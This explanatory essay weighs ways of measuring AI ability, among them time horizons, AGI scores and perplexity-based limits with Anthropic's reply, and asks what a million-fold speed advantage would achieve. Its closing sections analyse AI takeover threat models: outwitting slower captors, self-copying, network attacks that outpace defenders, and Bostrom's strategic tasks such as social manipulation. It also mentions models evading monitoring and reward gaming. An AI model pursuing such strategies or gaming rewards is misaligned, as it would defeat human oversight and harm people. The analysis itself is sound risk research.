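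### Time horizon

METR measures AI ability in hours of human work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success.

Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that time horizons had grown from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or about ten and a half doublings; a million-fold increase takes about twenty. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the longest time horizon is probably now well above 12 hours.

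The table shows what a million-fold increase would amount to, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Starting point | Time horizon | A million times longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 4.2 working years |
| The people METR timed | About 1.5 hours | 750 working years |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 6,000 working years |

The figure for people is low because they also failed many of the longer tasks. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was about eight times as capable as they were.

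A job of 6,000 working years might occupy 1,000 people for six years. An AI with that time horizon would have a 50% chance of completing it. The claim is coherent, but METR could not test it in the usual way, because no single person could do the job, and dividing the work among a team may change the total hours needed.

Ability also may not grow in proportion to time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 added about 7.1 hours to that. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe.

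More plausibly, human solution times multiply as tasks get harder, as Furneaux found with test problems. On Liu and colleagues' scale of difficulty, a million-fold increase in solution time is only about 17 equal steps. An employer who pays by the hour has good reason to count hours, while a researcher who wants to know whether progress is speeding up may do better to count steps.

Neither scale measures how fast the AI works. If Opus 4.6 ran a million times faster but took the same steps, it would succeed and fail on the same tasks, so its time horizon would still be 12 hours.

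### Speed as one ability in ten

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, and speed counts for only 10% of the score. The other nine abilities, also worth 10% each, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, and hearing.

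GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Each got 3 of the 10 points for speed, so making GPT-5 a million times faster could add at most 7 points, for a total of 64%. It would still score zero for storing long-term memories.

The equal weights are a choice, and someone who cared more about speed could give it more weight. But the total can't exceed 100%, so no machine could score more than 1.75 times GPT-5's score. A machine that far surpassed every human would get the same 100% as one that only just matched a well-educated adult.

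### Perplexity as "model IQ"

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Their plan, set out in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman adds in a post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming".

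That decision would require a scale that includes both people and machines. Alongside other tests, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that was not in its training data. For each token, we take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability)

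perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

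Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures below are for predicting OpenAI's own code. The probabilities assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
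| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Expected to be transformative, but unknown |

Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained informative while individual benchmarks have stopped being useful. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he sees the matter as urgent because he thinks that AI could help find much better training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress could then outpace work on monitoring and safety.

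Log-perplexity has a true zero, so we can calculate ratios, but they are small. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is an improvement of only 1.3 times, although over that range OpenAI went from a chatbot to models that produce new mathematics. Log-perplexity also can't reach zero, because nobody can predict text with complete certainty. Pachocki acknowledges that the lowest possible value is unknown. If we instead measure each model's distance from that value, the ratio depends on our estimate of it.

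| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5's distance from it | Distance at 0.76 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 3.6 |

If the floor is 0.67, a model a million times closer to it than GPT-3.5 would have to be within 0.0000003 of perfect prediction. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence, so the ratio of two models' distances from the floor would not be the ratio of their intelligence.

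Perplexity can help to compare language models with each other, but it can't be used to measure how much smarter they are than people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, machines overtook people before they could hold a reliable conversation.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but doubted that loss was the right measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

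Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models shows how much this matters. The figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the essay.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. All four capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so they can be compared with each other. According to a page of notes called *Epoch AI*, they are not directly comparable with the public scores, because Anthropic adds many benchmarks of its own.

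In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi finds the same weakness in OpenAI's graph. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexities, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came after pretraining.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. A limit on loss alone would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize a score instead of doing its task. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's further objection that developers could use the time at the limit to find better training methods.

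Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. Developers would also wait before using a new model to build its successor.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because the companies divide text into different tokens and test on different material. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and dividing text the same way OpenAI does. Its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies could report results per byte instead of per token, but they would still need to test on the same data.

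These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but in the essay Pachocki calls for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and lists reasoning among the advances that perplexity misses. Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5 and o3 is still a good reason not to use perplexity alone to determine which models are over the limit.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that minds can't be ranked on one scale because intelligence has many dimensions, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but that doesn't rank it above or below us in general.

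Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this argument in more detail. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to group or weight them. One reasonable formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give a very different number.

Ratios are especially sensitive to the formula used to combine abilities into one score. Suppose a machine reads a million times faster than a person and is equally good at solving puzzles. If we average the two ratios, the machine is about 500,000 times as able as the person. If we multiply them and take the square root, it is 1,000 times as able. If we count only puzzles, the machine and the person are equally able.

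This objection also applies to Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula weights each environment by its simplicity, but those weights depend on the choice of programming language, which is arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They don't treat such mistakes as proof of low intelligence, because people have blind spots too. An image-recognition program may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, and optical illusions fool people.

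But Kelly's conclusion goes too far. If a machine did better than people at every task, it would rank above them no matter how we weighted the tasks, so "smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely, because AI works so differently from a brain that people will probably keep some advantages, though that prediction doesn't make the phrase meaningless.

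A single score can also be useful without being complete. A decathlon total depends on a points table that officials could have drawn up differently, and a specialist can beat the champion in any one event. The total is still a good guide to all-round athletic ability, because people who do well in some events tend to do well in others. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated in a similar way, and psychologists call the shared part the general factor.

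Researchers have found a similar factor among AI models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that, across 591 language models and 12 tests, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that year that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Epoch found a smaller second dimension in 2025. Anthropic's models stood out on it because they did well at tasks that require many actions but less well at mathematics and vision.

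This is good evidence that one number can usefully rank language models, and it weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection as applied to these models. But the pattern may exist largely because developers build the models in similar ways and give the larger ones more training of every kind. Test-makers also tend to choose tasks that separate current models. If the data included both people and models, the factor would probably be weaker, since models can be excellent at mathematics and poor at interpreting everyday scenes.

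A general factor would not justify ratios even if every test ranked the models in the same order. It summarizes how the models differ from one another and has no true zero, so a score far above the rest would not mean that a model is a million times as intelligent.

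## What would a million-fold speed advantage achieve in the world?

A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would finish most projects sooner, but rarely a million times sooner. Most projects include some waiting for experiments, construction or other people, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Once that waiting takes up almost all of a project's time, extra speed makes hardly any difference.

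### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for computers that split a job among many processors. Let w be the share of a project's original time that goes on waiting, and s the speed factor for everything else. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Suppose a research team needs ten years for a project and spends 1% of that time waiting for experiments. A mind a million times faster does the team's 9.9 years of thinking in about five minutes, but the experiments still take 36.5 days, so the project finishes about 100 times faster. The fast mind experiences those 36.5 days as 100,000 years.

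| Share of the project spent waiting | Overall speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if thinking is 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 999 |
| One part in a million | 100 | 500,000 |

For the whole project to go even half a million times faster, waiting must take up no more than one millionth of the original time, or about five minutes in ten years.

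*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of AI agents. In its model, agents handle the routine work, but a person has to handle anything new. If new problems make up 20% of the work, even an unlimited number of agents can speed it up at most fivefold. The model is less convincing where AI can handle new problems itself, as it did when it found the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

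Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same size, but John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster computers tend to take on more work. The fast mind in the example needs only five minutes of thinking per project, so during the 36.5 days of waiting it could do the thinking for about 10,000 others. Each project would still take more than a month, but with 10,000 sets of laboratory equipment, the mind's total output could be close to a million times the team's.

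As AI speeds up biomedical research, waiting for biological processes soon takes up most of the remaining time. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are biological processes that nobody can speed up, such as the growth of cells. If AI makes the mental work 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months. The three fixed months grow from 8% of the total to 83%. Making the mental work a million times faster would save only one more week.

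Even this example may be too optimistic, because it counts ethics approval and peer review as mental work. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a paper. A faster reviewer saves most of the six hours, but the paper can still sit in a queue for months unless journals change how they work. Seven of the eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted thought a 25-fold speed-up of experiments was too high. One had needed time to collect blood samples from 200 people.

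### Kevin Kelly and "thinkism"

Kelly, who argued that we can't rank minds on one scale, had earlier coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without much work in the real world. In *Thinkism*, on The Technium, he attacks a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins by courier and has working nanotechnology two days later. He replies that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading existing research and thinking. Scientists need new data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, he says. Computer simulations can run faster than nature, but scientists still have to check them against real systems.

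Kelly is right that many discoveries require new data, but he underestimates how much people can still learn from data they already have. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of general relativity. Without Einstein, physicists might not have found it until much later, even though they didn't need a new experiment to do so.

*Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly reproduced in *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2013), collects older cases. The Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. Lenses were widespread by 1280, yet nobody described cells until 1665. These delays suggest that ideas were sometimes the missing part, though they could also reflect poor glass or a lack of money or interest.

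The reply also argues that better thinkers need less data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, but only because they had already seen him in other pictures. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of many proteins without a new experiment, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

### Ways to shorten the wait

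A fast mind could reduce the number of experiments by choosing them better. Suppose a chemist needs ten rounds of tests to find a good drug, and each round takes three months and depends on the results of the last, so the tests take two and a half years. If a month's thought between rounds would let the chemist succeed in four rounds, a mind a million times faster could do each month's thinking in under three seconds and finish the tests in one year. Each round would still take three months.

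Running experiments in parallel can save more time. One laboratory robot can test 1,536 compounds at once. If each test takes three days, the robot finishes them all in three days, while testing them one after another would take more than 12 years. But adding robots can't make a three-day test any shorter, and parallel tests don't help when each experiment depends on the one before.

Simulation works best where people already know the rules, as with the flow of electricity through a circuit. It is less reliable for a cell, because biologists don't know all the rules. And if an engineer thinks a million times faster but uses the same computer, an overnight simulation still takes all night. Second Thoughts points out a similar limit in AI research, where training a leading model takes a lot of time and expensive hardware however clever the researcher is.

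Some waiting comes from habits and budgets, and people can cut it when they have a strong enough reason. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation was three to four times faster during the Second World War, when governments spent heavily on research and scientists worked harder. This figure is a guess, and it is far below a million, but it suggests that the pace of research isn't fixed.

Mathematics and software involve the least waiting. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, and a programmer can often test a program in seconds. If any whole project can be sped up a million-fold, it will probably be in one of these fields.

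### Software projects in 2026

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If so, the project finished about 33 times sooner. The estimate is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

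The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Claude wrote the Rust version of Bun in about two days. Writing it instantly would have made the project only 1.2 times faster. A faster mind would also have shortened much of the remaining work, such as fixing about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from running. But some tests took more than a minute each, a slow disk sometimes froze everything for minutes, and the computer crashed several times when it ran out of space.

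Bun suited this approach because it already had a test suite that made over a million checks, so the agents could find out whether their code worked without asking anyone. The finished code still had to be made ready for release. Sumner added the new version to the main codebase on 14 May, and Anthropic's own coding tool was using it by 17 June, but on 8 July the public could still get it only as a test version. By then the team had done 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the translation had introduced.

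GitHub's project was slower. The company moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust, producing 800,000 lines of code. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says GitHub could not have afforded such a large rewrite before AI agents. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, and the engineer who did most of the work estimated that a team would once have needed a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). That is roughly four to seven times faster. GitHub made the change in 128 steps, had people review the code, and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026). These precautions probably explain part of the difference from Bun.

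Both projects are unusually favourable cases, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers doing ordinary work. Tools that suggest the next few words of code raised coding activity by 40%, and the cumulative gain reached 180% with agents that work on their own. But developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. The gap was wider for agents that work alongside a developer. IT Brew reports that these raised lines written by 741% but releases by only 20%.

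Demirer and colleagues blame the human part of the work. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, a project needs the two in fixed proportions, and higher values make replacement easier. In the formula that economists usually use, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × AI effort^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

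if the two kinds of effort have equal weight. With human effort fixed at 1, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by a million raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are just an illustration. If AI effort had a weight of 90%, the million-fold increase would slightly more than double output.

The estimate describes teams in which people still plan, review and approve the work, so the limit would change if AI took over those jobs too. But people's time would still limit how much they use apps, however fast developers produce them. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use.

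### Small advantages in long projects

Better thinking can save more time than faster thinking if its benefits multiply. Second Thoughts gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long over each one, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many layers of planning, so the effect could be much greater. A twofold advantage at each of twenty layers would multiply to about a millionfold, while a 10% advantage at each would multiply to less than sevenfold.

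Reliability multiplies in a similar way. If a project has 100 steps and someone gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is 90%. A small improvement in quality can therefore decide whether a long project succeeds.

But these calculations assume that nobody notices a mistake until the end. If a test catches each failure immediately, someone who is right 99% of the time only has to repeat about one step in a hundred. Speed can then make up for mistakes, as it did for Bun. The advantages also don't multiply if the layers share the same bottleneck, because a three-month experiment still takes three months however good the plan and the work on each step are.

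A story about the mathematician John von Neumann shows how speed and quality can substitute for each other. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour. To find how far the fly travels, most people add up its ever-shorter trips. The quick method is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann supposedly answered at once. The questioner guessed that he knew the quick method, but von Neumann said he had added up the trips.

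On a harder problem, the slow method might take too long even for von Neumann. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The lower figure is more likely if progress depends on a steady series of experiments, and the higher one if researchers keep missing breakthroughs they could already find in their data.

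### Could speed alone overpower people?

Some arguments about catastrophic risk assume only a mind of ordinary human intelligence running very fast. An early example is Vinge's prisoner, who outwits captors who think a million times more slowly. A more recent version holds that, beyond a certain level, extra intelligence adds little to most plans. On this view, an AI with an IQ of 140 that could take 100,000 times as many actions per second as a person might take over the world, even if some people did better on parts of an IQ test. Supporters compare this to strategy video games, in which serious players train to make more moves per minute.

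Video games are a weak comparison because a move in a game takes effect almost immediately. In the world, a factory takes months to build, and a person needs minutes to read and answer a message. Even light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which is over 18 hours of subjective time at a million times human speed. An AI copying itself to another computer would need 2.2 hours to send a terabyte of data over a line that carries a billion bits a second, or about 250 years of its subjective time.

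Speed would matter most in a conflict over computer networks, where an attacker can act within milliseconds and defenders may need an hour to hold a meeting. An attacker that thinks a million times faster than a human could do 114 years' worth of planning in that hour. This is a serious danger if the attacker is good enough to find a weakness and the defenders have only human speed. It is less serious if the defenders have equally fast AI systems or can disconnect the machines in time.

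A much smaller speed advantage would be enough for all of this. Suppose an attack would take humans five years of planning and a month of physical preparation. The planning would take less than two days at 1,000 times human speed and under three minutes at a million times, but the preparation would still take a month in both cases. The risk therefore depends more on what the AI can do without waiting for physical processes than on whether it thinks a thousand or a million times faster than a human.

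### Ten opponents, 100 points apart

Another view is that the difference in ability, rather than the ratio, decides a contest. It comes from the argument that intelligence is the logarithm of compute. If ten opponents had IQs of 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000, each would reliably beat the one below and lose to the one above. An IQ of 1,000 would give the same advantage over 900 as 200 gives over the average of 100, although the ratios are about 1.1 and 2.

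The reasoning is that the cleverer side can look for a task that it can do and its opponent can't. Suppose it takes 50 more IQ points to raise the chance of success on a task from 10% to 90%. If two opponents are 100 points apart and a task's difficulty is halfway between them, the cleverer one succeeds about 99% of the time and the other about 1%. If the cleverer side can make the contest depend on such tasks, it will nearly always win.

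On this view, a lead of 100 IQ points is enough to make an AI dangerous, so it doesn't need an IQ in the thousands. Speed could provide a lead of about that size in some contests. If the past trend in chess held, a million times the computing power would be worth about 95 IQ points, or roughly one place in the line of ten.

The weakest assumption is that the cleverer side gets to choose the contest. A grandmaster who starts without a queen or rooks can lose to a good club player, and a brilliant general can lose to a much larger army. Luck can also decide a contest, and the side that is better overall may be worse at the task that matters. Above an IQ of about 195, there are also no people to check the scale against. The picture explains well why a modest lead could be decisive, but it isn't evidence that every 100 points would have the same effect.

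### Bostrom's strategic tasks

Bostrom thinks we would learn almost nothing from knowing that an AI had an IQ of 6,455. He avoids both problems by asking which tasks an AI can do. His six strategic tasks are useful here because speed would help with some much more than others.

| Task | What a fast mind would still have to wait for |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Replies from other computers |
| Improving its own intelligence | Training runs and new chips |
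| Strategy | News of what others are doing |
| Social manipulation | People to read, reply and act |
| Technology research | Experiments and manufacturing |
| Making money | Customers, banks and deliveries |

An AI that was merely fast would probably gain most at hacking, since it could study a copy of the target's software without waiting for anyone. It would gain less at persuading people, though it could talk to many at once. Success at one task could also help with another. An AI good at making money could pay people to do research, and one good at manipulation could persuade researchers to improve it.

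This approach assumes that the list includes the tasks that matter. It also defines a "superpower" strictly, as outdoing the rest of civilisation combined. An AI could fall short of that at all six tasks and still do great harm by combining its abilities, or by acting before anyone responded. The rest of civilisation also becomes harder to outdo as other AI systems improve, so an AI that stays the same could lose a superpower it once had.

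Researchers can test an AI's hacking skills on a practice network, but they can't safely test whether it could manipulate a real government. They would have to rely on smaller experiments, such as seeing whether it can change volunteers' minds, and results from a short conversation may not predict what it could do over a year.
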